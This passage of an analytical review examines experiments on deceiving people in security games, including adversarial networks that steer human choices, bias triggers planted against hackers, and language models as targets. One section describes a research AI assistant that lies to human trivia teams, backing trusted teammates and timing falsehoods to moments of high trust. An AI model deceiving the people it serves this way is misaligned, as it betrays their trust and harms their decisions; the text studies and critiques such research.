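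The false warnings don't give a rational attacker who knows $q$ any false beliefs. He knows that half of the warnings on this computer are false, just as a poker player may know how often an opponent bluffs. He withdraws because the defender has set the odds so that he can't expect to gain by ignoring a warning.

### What the players did

Cranford and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them a dollar plus two cents per point. Each player took part in one of three conditions.

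| Condition | Players | Attack rate for a rational attacker | Actual attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| True and false warnings | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| The same, with the share of false warnings stated | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

False warnings helped the defender, but much less than the theory predicted. Players attacked unguarded computers about 80 per cent of the time, whereas rational attackers would have done so half the time. They attacked after 71 to 73 per cent of warnings, true or false, because nothing in the game let them tell the difference. The attack rate hardly changed over the four rounds. The conditions ran at different times, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap of almost 20 points is too large to dismiss for that reason.

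After a warning, attacking and withdrawing are worth the same to the attacker, and the prediction of 33 per cent assumes that he then withdraws, as the defender would prefer. In practice the scheme makes attacking very slightly worse, but only an extremely careful player would notice. A player who valued the options correctly and followed the logit rule would attack after about half of the warnings. If he also attacked whenever he got no warning, his overall attack rate would be about 67 per cent. Random error could therefore account for 34 of the 46 percentage points between the predicted and observed attack rates, leaving 12 or 13 to be explained another way.

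For the same reason, attacking after a warning hardly counts as a bad choice. Total points did not differ between the conditions. The design implies this result however players respond to warnings, as long as they attack when there is no warning. A player who found attacking more fun than withdrawing could attack with almost no loss of points.

Telling players how often the warnings were false made no difference. Cranford and colleagues conclude that people ignored the percentages or didn't know how to use them. If players had been attacking because they overestimated the share of false warnings, the correct figure should have reduced their attacks. But even players who understood the figure had little reason to stop, because attacking was worth about zero.

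### How remembered outcomes produce the bias

To explain the extra attacks, Cranford and colleagues use instance-based learning, a theory in which people choose by recalling how similar choices turned out. Their model runs in ACT-R, a general computer model of human cognition, mostly with its standard settings. Each memory, or instance, records the situation, the choice and the outcome. Its activation is

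$$A_i=\ln\sum_j t_j^{-0.5}+\text{similarity}+\text{noise},$$

where the $t_j$ are the times since the experience occurred. Similarity is zero for a perfect match with the present situation and negative otherwise. The activations determine how much each memory counts:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{A_i}}{\sum_j e^{A_j}},\qquad V=\sum_iP_iV_i.$$

This is the logit formula again, applied to memories instead of actions. The expected outcome $V$ is an average of the remembered outcomes $V_i$, and the model attacks if $V$ is above zero. Other things being equal, a memory four times as old counts half as much.

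The model first picks the computer with the highest expected outcome. After it sees whether there is a warning, it makes a new estimate from memories matched only on whether a warning appeared. Cranford and colleagues left out the rewards, penalties and probabilities at this stage because the message box covered them on the players' screens.

After each choice, the model stores both the actual outcome and the expected one. Suppose a player's only experience of attacking after a warning is a win of 5 points, so she expects 5 the next time. She attacks and loses 6. If she remembers only outcomes, the average of 5 and −6 is −0.5, and she withdraws after the next warning. If she also remembers expecting 5, the average of 5, 5 and −6 is about 1.3, and she attacks again. These averages ignore the age of the memories. Her expectation has counted as evidence, and Cranford and colleagues call the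 result confirmation bias.

The model matched the players closely, and its attack rate on each trial was typically within about 4 percentage points of theirs. Like the real players, the simulated players ranged from some who usually obeyed the warnings to many who attacked almost every time. In the condition that stated the percentage of false warnings, the version of the model that ignored the percentages fitted better than one that used them, which attacked too rarely.

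This fit depends heavily on the stored expectations. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, report that without them the model attacked on about 49 per cent of trials instead of 79. The 2021 paper reports that an earlier model without stored expectations attacked after nearly 50 per cent of warnings, which would make its overall rate about 67 per cent. The size of the effect attributed to the expectations therefore depends on which comparison one uses.

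This model has no rule that discounts contrary evidence, so in that sense the bias does emerge. But the researchers' 2018 model deliberately kept expectations out of memory, and they chose to store them after seeing that people attacked more often than the model did. They defend the change as a return to how ACT-R normally works, which is reasonable, but the close fit is still not a successful prediction.

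Stored expectations also don't explain by themselves why the error favours attacking. When all memories count equally, adding the current average to them doesn't change the average. It only makes the next outcome count for less, so pessimism becomes as hard to correct as optimism. Cranford and colleagues say that this is why some players never attacked after a warning. The push toward attacking probably comes partly from the model's starting memories, which include an imaginary win of 5 points for attacking after a warning, although the true average is zero. Cranford and colleagues say that experience soon outweighs these memories, but stored expectations would carry some of the early optimism forward. In the condition without warnings, they raised the starting value to 10 because the model could otherwise get stuck in a cycle of not attacking.

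### Warnings adapted to each player

If players attack because they have caught the defender bluffing, a spell of honesty should restore their trust. Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, tested this idea in 2020. Their scheme divides the game into blocks of ten trials and decides before each block whether to use only true warnings or to mix in false ones. From the player's record, it estimates the probability $p$ that he will attack after a warning, with recent choices counting for more. It also predicts how far an honest block would lower that probability, by $\Delta$, because every attack after a true warning ends in a loss. With $r$ trials left after the block, the scheme chooses honesty if

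$$\frac{10}{3}(1-p)<\frac{r}{3}\,\Delta.$$

The left side is the number of extra attacks that honesty allows, since an honest block has about 3.3 fewer warnings and a share $1-p$ of those would have prevented an attack. The right side estimates how many later attacks the restored trust will prevent. For a player who attacks after 70 per cent of warnings and has 60 trials left, honesty allows one extra attack and is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of attacking after a warning by more than 5 percentage points.

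Ninety-nine people played against this scheme. They attacked less often than earlier players did against the fixed scheme, but the defender's result was only slightly better, and well below the model's prediction. Honest blocks contain fewer warnings, so players had more chances to attack unguarded computers. The comparison is also imperfect because these players earned one cent a point and the earlier players earned two.

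About 44 per cent of the players attacked on at least 95 per cent of trials, which the model had not predicted. The scheme gave them almost nothing but honest blocks because, under its formula, the defender loses nothing by being honest when $p$ is 1. The honest warnings had no effect on them either. In a survey afterwards, almost 23 per cent of this group said they ignored the warnings and about 10 per cent said they always attacked. The paper calls those who ignored the warnings a majority, which doesn't match its figures. None of the other players said they ignored the warnings.

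Cranford and colleagues then built a version of the model that ignores warnings. It attacked on 96 per cent of trials and matched this group well. The model does not have to include a stubborn belief that the warnings are false, because attacking is profitable on average for anyone who disregards them. The original model predicted the other 56 per cent accurately, but the researchers had separated the two groups by the same behaviour that the model was supposed to predict.

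*Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling* proposes another method, which runs a copy of the memory model alongside each player and corrects its memories after every trial. For example, if the player attacks when the copy expected a loss, the method replaces that expectation with the computer's reward. In each round, the copy predicted between 86 and 91 per cent of players' choices. Always guessing "attack" would have been right about 79 per cent of the time. When an analyst is watching, the defender shows whichever message makes an attack more likely, so that the player learns from the loss. Otherwise she shows the one that makes an attack less likely. In simulation, this led to an average of only 2.7 per cent fewer attacks than people made under the fixed scheme. The researchers left tests on people for later.

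A scheme that isn't based on a named bias seems to have done at least as well. In *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, Cooney, Wang and colleagues trained decision trees and neural networks on 17,786 choices that players of the same game had made after a warning. The most important predictor in the decision trees was how often players saw warnings. The defender therefore warns less often, leaving out some true warnings and some false ones so that the share of false warnings stays the same. Because some true warnings are left out, a player who gets no warning can now be caught too.

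Sending fewer warnings is worse for the defender than the original scheme if the attacker is rational. If the defender sends three-quarters as many warnings for the computer with the 36 per cent chance of an analyst, the player finds it unguarded and without a warning 37 per cent of the time, up from 28. A player who attacked after 72 per cent of warnings under the original scheme would then have to attack after fewer than about 63 per cent of them for the defender to gain. Cooney and colleagues report that human players in experiments did obey warnings more often, and that the defender did better than under the original scheme. However, *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling*, which shares several authors with their paper, says that such algorithms bring no substantial improvement.

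### Which account the data favour

Shinde and Doshi's formula has no human data behind it, so the experiments can support it only indirectly. Attack rates in the Insider Attack Game can't alone separate it from the memory model, because both predict that players will hold on to their expectations. Under the formula, an outcome counts for less the more it conflicts with the prediction, whereas in the memory model a surprising outcome counts as much as any other of the same age, but stored expectations also count. An experiment could test this difference by comparing how players react to mild and severe surprises and asking them what they expect before each choice.

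The memory model has more support, since it describes how a little over half of the players in the adaptive experiment behaved. Its predictions for new situations have been less reliable. It didn't predict the behaviour of the players who ignored warnings. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity* (Cranford, Ou and colleagues, 2023) found another failure when it studied players who might miss a warning or see one that the defender hadn't sent. This uncertainty changed players' behaviour in a different direction than the model predicted, and the researchers revised the model.

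The data therefore favour the view that players choose from remembered outcomes over the view that they are perfectly rational, but they don't establish that confirmation bias caused the extra attacks. Random error, inattention to the warnings and a taste for attacking could produce much the same attack rates with almost no loss to the players. Even if the bias is real, it mostly works against the deceiver in this game. A player who keeps believing that warnings are bluffs is harder to deceive, unlike the simulated intruder on a honeypot, who is deceived further because he holds to his first impression.

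## Adversaries trained to steer people's choices

Models of attackers in security games start from a theory of how people judge odds or remember outcomes. A deceiver can also work without a theory, by recording many people's choices and training a neural network to predict the next one. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tested this approach on people in three simple tasks, without specifying a bias at any stage.

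Dezfouli and colleagues used records of people doing each task under ordinary conditions to train a recurrent neural network to predict each choice from what had happened before it. The network condenses this history into three to ten numbers, depending on the task. The researchers then trained a reinforcement learning program, the deceiver, on this network, because training it on people would have taken far too long. The program controlled either the rewards or the order of the trials, and it received a point whenever the network did what the researchers wanted. They then tested the trained program on new players.

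### Equal rewards, unequal choices

The first task comes from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, who designed it for a competition. A player chooses 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right. A smiley face means that he has won a cent, and a sad face means that he has won nothing. Before each choice, the deceiver decides whether each square will pay, and the player sees the result only for the square he picks. The deceiver wants him to pick one particular square, the favoured one. (The papers call this the "target" action, but here the target is the player.)

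Each square must carry a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 trials, so if the deceiver holds rewards back for too long, the square carries one on every remaining trial. The deceiver therefore can't make one square better than the other overall. It also never falsifies a result, unlike the deceivers who poison an algorithm's rewards.

The network learned from data Dan and Loewenstein had published on 484 people who played with other reward schedules. Against the deceiver, 157 new players chose the favoured square 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had chosen both squares equally. In simulation, the network chose it 76.4 per cent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect differences between the two groups of people. The deceiver may also have learned to exploit errors in the network that real players don't share.

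Simulated games against the network show how the deceiver timed the rewards. In one game, it began with an unbroken run of rewards on the favoured square. Once the simulated player was regularly choosing that square, the deceiver used up the other square's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to pick it. It also rewarded the favoured square less often, which saved rewards for later without changing the player's choices much. When the player switched to the other square, the deceiver briefly rewarded the favoured square more often to bring the player back.

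Another simulated player tended to alternate. After it left the favoured square and found no reward on the other, it usually went back on the next trial. The deceiver put a reward on the other square for that trial, so the player kept missing rewards by one turn.

### Why the timing works

A short calculation shows what the deceiver needs. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the player picks the other square on trial $t$, and let $W$ be the set of 25 trials on which it pays. Dividing the rewards he can expect to find there by the number of times he can expect to pick it gives the rate at which it seems to pay:

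$$\frac{\sum_{t\in W}q_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{100}q_t}=0.25\times\frac{\text{average }q_t\text{ on paying trials}}{\text{average }q_t\text{ on all trials}}.$$

If the player picked the other square with the same probability on every trial, that square would seem to pay 25 per cent of the time no matter what the deceiver did. The deceiver can mislead him about the rate only if his choices vary in a way it can predict.

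Suppose he picks the other square with probability 0.05 on half of the trials and 0.4 on the other half, and the deceiver can tell which trials are which. It puts all 50 rewards on the 0.05 trials. The other square then seems to reward him about 6 per cent of the time and the favoured one about 31 per cent, although each carries a reward on 25 per cent of trials.

A careful statistician who saw only these results and assumed fixed odds would also prefer the favoured square. The player's false belief comes from accurate but unrepresentative evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that he weighs evidence badly. It also doesn't show that he loses money, because always picking the favoured square earns 25 cents, the same as tossing a coin earns on average. Only a player who worked out when the hidden rewards were due could do much better.

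### Different players need different tricks

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a deceiver on 1,000 simulated Q-learners, which follow the learning algorithm described earlier, and it used different tactics. A few early rewards on the favoured square were enough to keep the Q-learner choosing it 70 to 80 per cent of the time, as long as the other square gave no rewards. Late in the game, the deceiver used up the other square's rewards and put rewards on the favoured one more often to cancel their effect.

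| Choices the deceiver trained on | Player in the test | Favoured square chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners' | Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Q-learners' | Network imitating people | 58.1% |
| People's | Network imitating people | 76.4% |
| People's | Network imitating Q-learners | 55.2% |
| People's | People | 70% |

An adversary trained on the wrong kind of player lost most of its advantage. Q-learning is a common model of how people learn from rewards, so the 58.1 per cent result suggests that an adversary trained on a standard formula may be much less effective at exploiting people. However, only the last row comes from real players.

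### Provoking slips

In the second task, players see 350 shapes one after another. They have to press the space bar for a common shape, such as an orange circle, and hold back for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appears 35 times, or 10% of the total. The deceiver controls only the order of the shapes, not how many of each there are, and it doesn't react to the individual player.

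The network learned from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order and made 9.5 errors on average. Another 139 people saw them in the deceiver's order and averaged 11.7 errors, about 23 per cent more. The comparison excludes anyone who made 32 or more errors. If the deceiver's order pushed some players over that limit, the reported difference is too small. The first group had to play before the deceiver could be trained, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

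People more often fail to hold back as the task goes on, so the deceiver put more of the rare shapes toward the end. It didn't bunch them all there, which would probably have alerted players.

These players had correct information and knew what an error was worth. They also knew not to press the bar at a blue triangle, but sometimes pressed it anyway. The deceiver could exploit these slips because their rate rose over time. A model that treats them as random errors with a constant rate would give the deceiver no way to exploit them.

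### Building trust and spending it

The third task is a ten-round game between an investor and a trustee. In each round, the investor receives 20 units and sends some of them, $I$, to the trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee returns a share $r$ of the tripled sum. For the round, the two earn

$$\text{investor}=20-I+3rI,\qquad \text{trustee}=3(1-r)I.$$

The investor gains by investing if $r$ is above one-third. The deceiver plays the trustee and can return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, so the investor loses money at the two lowest repayments.

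Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play as investors against a trustee whose repayments were random. The investors generally sent more after a generous repayment, although one repayment did not predict the next. The researchers used the investors' choices to train the network and then two trustees, one to earn as much as possible and the other to leave both sides with equal earnings.

The selfish trustee, which played against 209 people, began with high repayments and then cut them sharply. It returned nothing in the last round, when there was no more trust to gain. If an investor sent very little in the early rounds, the trustee returned up to 75 per cent to encourage her. It earned significantly more than the random or fair trustee. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares these investors with language models, puts the selfish trustee's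 earnings at 273 units.

The fair trustee played 155 people and achieved a smaller gap in earnings than either of the others. The repayment that makes a single round equal is

$$r=\frac23-\frac{10}{3I}.$$

If the investor sends 10 units and the trustee returns one-third of what it receives, both sides earn 20. The trustee returned around 30 per cent in such cases. If the investor sends fewer than 5 units, she earns more than the trustee even when it returns nothing. The fair trustee therefore also made high repayments early on to encourage larger investments, which let it balance the totals later.

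Both trustees relied on people's habit of trusting a partner who has treated them well. Whether this harmed investors depended only on the goal the researchers had set for the trustee. The habit is often sensible. Someone who invests more after fair treatment is drawing a reasonable conclusion from what she knows, but with the selfish trustee that conclusion is false, and the trustee profits from her mistake. Telling her the trustee's strategy would correct the mistake, so this is belief-based deception.

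### What the network says about models that name a bias

These experiments support the earlier point that a deceiver can work from a forecast of people's choices without knowing the reasons for them. They don't rule out a role for biases. Dezfouli and colleagues describe the habits their networks learned as "distilled, implicit generalizations of the traditional cognitive biases" and leave the connection to future research, but this description already assumes the connection that such research would have to prove. Unrepresentative evidence, slips during routine responses and misplaced trust could explain the results of the three tasks, and none of these requires a person to misjudge correct information in the way prospect theory describes.

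For comparison, one deceiver in the competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced does start from a named tendency. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) assumed that people like regularity for its own sake. Their algorithm follows the same rule of 25 rewards per option. The favoured option gives a reward on every second choice at first, then on every third, and later on every fifth. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops until the player commits to the favoured one again. The other option gives a reward only on trials when the favoured one does too, or at the end of the game.

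This algorithm got 262 players to choose the favoured option 69.8 per cent of the time. It beat every other entry in the competition and led the best schedule fixed in advance by about 5 percentage points. Its few hand-written rules, based on an intuition about people, apparently did as well as the neural network, which was trained on data from 484 people and reached 70 per cent. However, the two were tested on different people at different times, so nobody has compared them directly.

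It is less clear whether the intuition was right. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether players liked the predictability, felt in control or wanted to avoid uncertainty. Their algorithm also hides the other option's rewards, as the neural network's deceiver does. They point out that a player who rarely tries that option seldom finds a reward there, and so tries it even less. This could explain some or all of the effect. A version that hid those rewards equally well but rewarded the favoured option irregularly would show how much the regularity adds.

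The players earned about 25 cents on average, no more than by choosing at random. Those who chose the two options almost equally earned 28 cents, compared with 24.6 for the rest. This suggests that trying both options was worthwhile, but the players decided how much to explore, and people who explore may differ in other ways.

A deceiver who uses a named model doesn't need hundreds of people's choices in the task they want to exploit, but the wrong model can do badly. Dan and Loewenstein tested reward schedules on a simulated Q-learner. A schedule based on the correct model led it to choose the favoured option 64 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a schedule based on a different model of learning. A rule of thumb that puts the favoured option's rewards first and the other option's last achieved 55 per cent. When the schedule could respond to each choice, the correct model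 achieved 70 per cent and the wrong one 52.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers' report on the competition, concludes that quantitative models shaped behaviour most successfully. This seems to contradict the victory of an algorithm based on a verbal idea about patterns. The competition had separate tracks for fixed and responsive schedules, which may explain the discrepancy. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues won with a responsive algorithm, and they describe an earlier preprint from the organisers as covering only fixed schedules.

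*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) combines neural networks with psychological theories to find out how past rewards affect later choices. The paper doesn't study deception, but the same approach might identify which of people's habits a trained deceiver exploits.

All networks of this kind are also limited because they learn from people in ordinary conditions, while a deceiver creates conditions that few of those people ever met. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to reduce the risk of wild predictions in such cases, and they suggest retraining on new players whenever an attack fails. A correct theory of a bias should hold up better in unfamiliar situations because it explains why people err, rather than only describing their past choices. The experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues don't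 test this, because each deceiver played the same task that its network had learned.

### An assistant that turns on its team

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, compared a psychological model with a learned one by having an AI assistant use each to mislead people. Seventy-five university students played a trivia game in person in teams of three. In each of 25 rounds, the players chose a difficulty level and answered a question individually. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. Finally, they learned the correct answer and their score.

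If $A_{ij}$ is the share of player $i$'s points that goes to team member $j$, and $p_j$ is 1 if that member is right and 0 otherwise, the team scores

$$\text{Score}=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}A_{ij}\,p_j.$$

The team therefore does best when its players know whom to believe. For the first ten rounds, the assistant did not try to mislead anyone and was right 75 per cent of the time. In each of the other 15, it decided whether to lie. When it lied and the player with the best record so far was wrong, it backed that player's answer, so that a trusted teammate would already support the lie. It still had to give enough correct answers to keep some influence.

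The psychological model treats trust as a running record of successes and failures. With $n_s$ correct answers and $n_f$ wrong ones, a player's trust follows a beta distribution with an average of

$$\frac{1+w_sn_s}{2+w_sn_s+w_fn_f},$$

where $w_s$ and $w_f$ measure how strongly the player reacts to each. If both are 1 and the assistant has been right in eight of ten rounds, average trust is 0.75. One more correct answer and three lies bring it down to only 0.63, because the model remembers the good start. The learned model is a small neural network that sees only the last five rounds. In its view, an assistant with that recent record has mostly been wrong.

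Twelve teams faced the assistant using the psychological model, and 13 faced the one using the learned model. Average scores fell in both groups, but the fall was statistically significant only with the learned model ($p<0.01$, compared with $p=0.12$ for the psychological model). The difference between the two was also significant ($p<0.05$). The learned model also predicted best how players would divide their points. The psychological model predicted individual shares less accurately than an assumption of equal shares did.

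Prediction's apparent advantage over theory may have another cause, because the two assistants differed in more than their model of trust. One tried to maximise the harm that its presence did to the team, with an extra adjustment for its ratio of right to wrong answers, while the other tried to minimise the score. One used the history of the whole game and planned to the end of it, while the other used the last five rounds and planned five ahead. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

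The baseline is a bigger problem, because Musaffar and colleagues compare each team's last 15 rounds with its own first ten, and no team kept a reliable assistant for the whole game. Neither fatigue nor harder questions seems to explain the fall. The paper's breakdown by difficulty covers only the 15 of 25 teams with enough questions, but it shows that the mix of easy and hard questions hardly changed. Average accuracy in that breakdown was about 42 per cent in the early rounds and 45 per cent in the later ones.

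Losing good advice could explain much of it, though. Suppose the players are each right 42 per cent of the time and everyone always gets an equal share of the points. With an assistant that is right 75 per cent of the time, the team earns about 50 per cent of the available points. If the assistant is then right only a third of the time, the team earns about 40 per cent, even without any manipulation of trust. A comparison with control teams, whose assistant became equally inaccurate but made its errors at random, would show how much the strategy added.

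The players gave fewer points to the learned-model assistant's answer as the game went on ($p<0.001$), so they weren't trusting it blindly, but they did not learn to rely more on their best player. Musaffar and colleagues warn that assistants could exploit automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But relying on an assistant that has been right three times out of four isn't obviously a bias. The teams had learned from the first ten rounds that the assistant was usually right, which was true then but later stopped being true. The players also found out the right answer after every question. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the harm could be greater where feedback is slow or missing, but their models need accurate records of who was right, so the attack would also be harder to plan there.

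The timing of the lies may matter more than their number. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated people who come to trust an AI system after successes and abandon it after failures. More frequent attacks did not always do more damage, because the system cannot mislead a user who has stopped relying on it. An attack timed for a moment of high trust did more damage with fewer errors. The simulations included no human players. Fan and colleagues also searched 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

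### The same games with language models

Zhang, Wang and their colleagues (not the group that modelled crime on the metro) repeated the two-option and trust tasks with the language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In the two-option task, each model played a space explorer looking for gold coins on planet X or Y. The researchers trained a separate network and deceiver for each model, with planet X as the favoured option.

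| Model | X chosen with random rewards | X chosen against the deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

GPT-3.5 behaved the most like people, who chose the favoured option 70 per cent of the time. It sometimes switched after a run of failures, and it switched after a reward about as often as people did. Its adversary had to use much the same tactics as the one for people: a run of early rewards, hidden rewards on the other option and extra rewards after a lapse.

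The other three models explored briefly, settled on whichever planet first gave a reward, and hardly ever left it. With random rewards, GPT-4's 57 per cent is an average of games in which it nearly always chose X and games in which it nearly always chose Y. The deceiver only had to influence which planet the model settled on, and could then use up the rewards on Y almost unnoticed.

This rigidity makes the models easier to steer than people, but it hardly lowers their rewards in the game itself, because staying on one planet earns as much as switching when the two are equally good. Over 100 trials with random rewards, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 earned about one reward fewer than people, and Gemini-1.5 earned the same as people. Staying put would lose more rewards if the other planet became better halfway through, but the experiment didn't test this.

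In the trust task, all four models, like people, invested more after high repayments, though DeepSeek-V3 barely reacted. GPT-3.5 also tended to keep investing when the selfish trustee paid back little, as people did. That trustee took 377 units from GPT-3.5, compared with 273 from people. Gemini-1.5 finished slightly ahead of the trustee, with 224 units to 205. These totals imply that Gemini-1.5 invested between 11 and 12 of its 20 units per round on average.

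GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 protected themselves from the selfish trustee by investing little, and it earned less than they did. The same caution limited their earnings with the other trustees. The random trustee returns half of the tripled sum on average, so each unit invested brings back 1.5, yet both models rarely invested more than 10, even after the highest repayments. With the fair trustee, they steadily reduced their investments despite moderate repayments, and both sides ended up with low earnings. Zhang and colleagues find that the models that best resisted the selfish trustee were also the most wary of the fair one.

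All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and they differ so much that the results are a poor guide to later models. Vulnerability also depends on the game. GPT-3.5 was the hardest model to steer when choosing between two planets and the easiest to exploit when it played an investor.

Musaffar and colleagues gave four language models the records of the human trivia teams, including who had been right in earlier rounds and what the players had said to each other, and asked them to divide the points. They warned the models that some teammates might be giving wrong answers on purpose. All four models still scored significantly lower in the rounds with attacks. Giving the models the record of past performance for the whole game instead of three rounds made little difference to their scores, but including the players' conversations raised them noticeably.

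DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams over the whole game. But its score and o3-mini's fell the most under attack. These were the two models that reason step by step before answering. Musaffar and colleagues speculate that an early error grows as the reasoning proceeds, but they also note that these models had the best scores before the attack, so their scores had more room to fall. The models received the same worsening advice as the people had, so their lower scores don't show whether the cause was deception or the loss of a good adviser either.

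## Bias triggers tested on human hackers

Researchers have also tried to trigger named biases in skilled hackers as they attack a network. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US director of national intelligence, funds this work through its ReSCIND programme (Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses). Washington Technology's *IARPA makes awards in 4-year effort studying hacker psychology* (2024) reported the programme's launch. In its call for proposals, IARPA asked for ways of "inducing or intensifying cognitive biases" so that attackers waste time and effort.

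The GAMBiT project tested bias triggers on 61 people between July 2024 and March 2025. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* that defenders can systematically trigger biases to make attackers less efficient.

### A network with planted cues

Each participant had two eight-hour days to break into a simulated business network and steal valuable data. The network had 38 virtual machines, 13 of which formed the only complete route to the most valuable data. Participants couldn't see this route in advance. All of them had passed a skills test, and their scores put them in an "Expert" or "Open" division.

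In two of the three rounds, the researchers planted triggers, which are plausible files, accounts or settings that present the attacker with a tempting but unhelpful option. The table shows how many people came across each of the five most common triggers and how many of those people interacted with them. The paper's percentages imply 19 people in total, so the figures probably cover only one round.

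| Cue | Bias it is meant to set off | Encountered it | Interacted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy protected by a password | Sunk cost | 18 | 10 |
| Familiar commands that do something unexpected | Confirmation bias, sunk cost | 14 | 8 |
| Accounts with administrators' names but not their powers | Base-rate neglect | 13 | 9 |
| Note offering login details as a shortcut | Loss aversion | 17 | 12 |
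| Files with eye-catching names | Availability bias | 10 | 6 |

The rounds ran one after another. Nineteen people completed the first, with cues, and 20 completed the second, without them. In the third, 22 people faced cues again, some of which were placed more prominently. The researchers recruited and screened people for the second and third rounds together but don't report how they divided them between the two. If the assignment wasn't random, the two groups may have differed from the start. Dropouts may also have created differences, since only 42 of the 64 people scheduled for these rounds completed them.

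### Less progress and more alerts

Beltz and colleagues ranked progress from 1, at the entry point, to 12, at the most valuable machines. Most people never got past rank 2. The median was higher in the round without cues than in either round with them, but the evidence for a difference between the three groups is weak ($p=0.0495$).

In the clearest result, players aimed an average of 67.8 per cent of their commands at the 13 machines on the route in the round without cues, and 49.5 per cent in the third round ($p=0.003$). The researchers assigned each command to the machine that the player had most recently named. One sentence in the paper gives the share as lower without cues, but the averages and the paper's conclusion show the reverse. The statistics for this comparison fit 39 people, three fewer than completed the two rounds, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

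It is unclear how the cues would have lowered the share. According to the paper, the researchers placed them at key points along the route, where commands spent on a cue would still count as on the route. Unless some cues were on other machines, they must have lowered the share by sending people elsewhere. Individual results also varied almost twice as much with cues as without, so if the cues caused the difference, they diverted some people much more than others.

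The third round also produced more alerts from the intrusion detection system on one early machine ($p=0.038$). But Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) say in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* that the researchers expanded the system's rules for that round, so the extra alerts may come from better detection. Beltz and colleagues also describe the additional alerting as an improvement for both the second and third rounds, in which case it wouldn't explain the difference.

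These are some of many possible comparisons, and by its own account, the paper presents only a selection of its findings on the attack route. The result for commands would remain statistically significant after correction for about 15 tests, but the results for progress and alerts would lose significance after correction for just two.

Attempts to trace the effects to single cues mostly failed. People who came across the fake administrator accounts didn't interact with administrator accounts significantly more than others did. They also took about as long, and used about as many commands, before first trying to gain higher privileges. A cue that closed the attacker's session did not noticeably increase attempts to log back in. Beltz and colleagues note that the effects of cues close to one another are hard to separate.

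The note with login details seems to have had a larger effect. Players in the third round used a larger share of their attack techniques on the machine that held the note than players without cues did ($p<0.01$). People who found the note also used more techniques on that machine ($p=0.02$), but this comparison is partly circular because they had to explore the machine to find the note.

### Bias or an ordinary decoy

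The control network had no cues, so its players could not waste time on them. The comparison measures the effect of adding false leads to a network, and false leads waste unbiased attackers' time too.

If trying the login details in the note takes one minute, the alternative takes an hour, and the details work with probability $p$, then trying them first takes an average of $1+60(1-p)$ minutes. That is less than an hour whenever $p$ is above one in 60, so an unbiased attacker would usually try them. Beltz and colleagues treat an immediate attempt as biased because it carries a higher risk of detection. But Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* that the experiment had no real penalty equivalent to getting caught. Trying the details immediately was therefore less risky than it would be in a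 real attack.

The fake administrator accounts fit their supposed bias, base-rate neglect, even less well. Beltz and colleagues say the cue works because attackers act on a general expectation that such accounts have special powers. An attacker who does this is relying on the base rate, not neglecting it. The cue misleads him because the defender has made this network an exception, so this is belief-based deception.

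An earlier experiment shows that decoys can work without a cue for a particular bias. *The Tularosa study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes a test with over 130 professionals who attack networks to check their security. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants it might contain deception. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, by Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, reports that attack behaviour changed most when decoys were present and the participants knew that deception was possible.

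A warning of this kind doesn't identify which machines are decoys, so it doesn't correct a false belief about any particular machine. It may even make an attacker doubt the real ones. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) reports that decoys slowed and confused experienced attackers. Decoys like these would be expected to reduce attackers' progress, as seen in GAMBiT, whether or not the cues also triggered biases.

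A better control would keep the false leads and remove only the feature that is supposed to set off the bias. Players would have to be assigned at random and play during the same period. Each bias would need its own comparison:

- For loss aversion, one group could read that the slower method would lose them an hour and another that the shortcut would gain them an hour. The login details and their chance of working would be the same.
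- For the sunk-cost fallacy, players could find the same locked file either after long work on it or with no work behind them. Its likely value and the remaining work would have to be the same.
- For base-rate neglect, the researchers could tell some players how many of the accounts with administrators' names really have special powers. Players with a false belief should then change their behaviour, while those who neglect base rates should change it much less.

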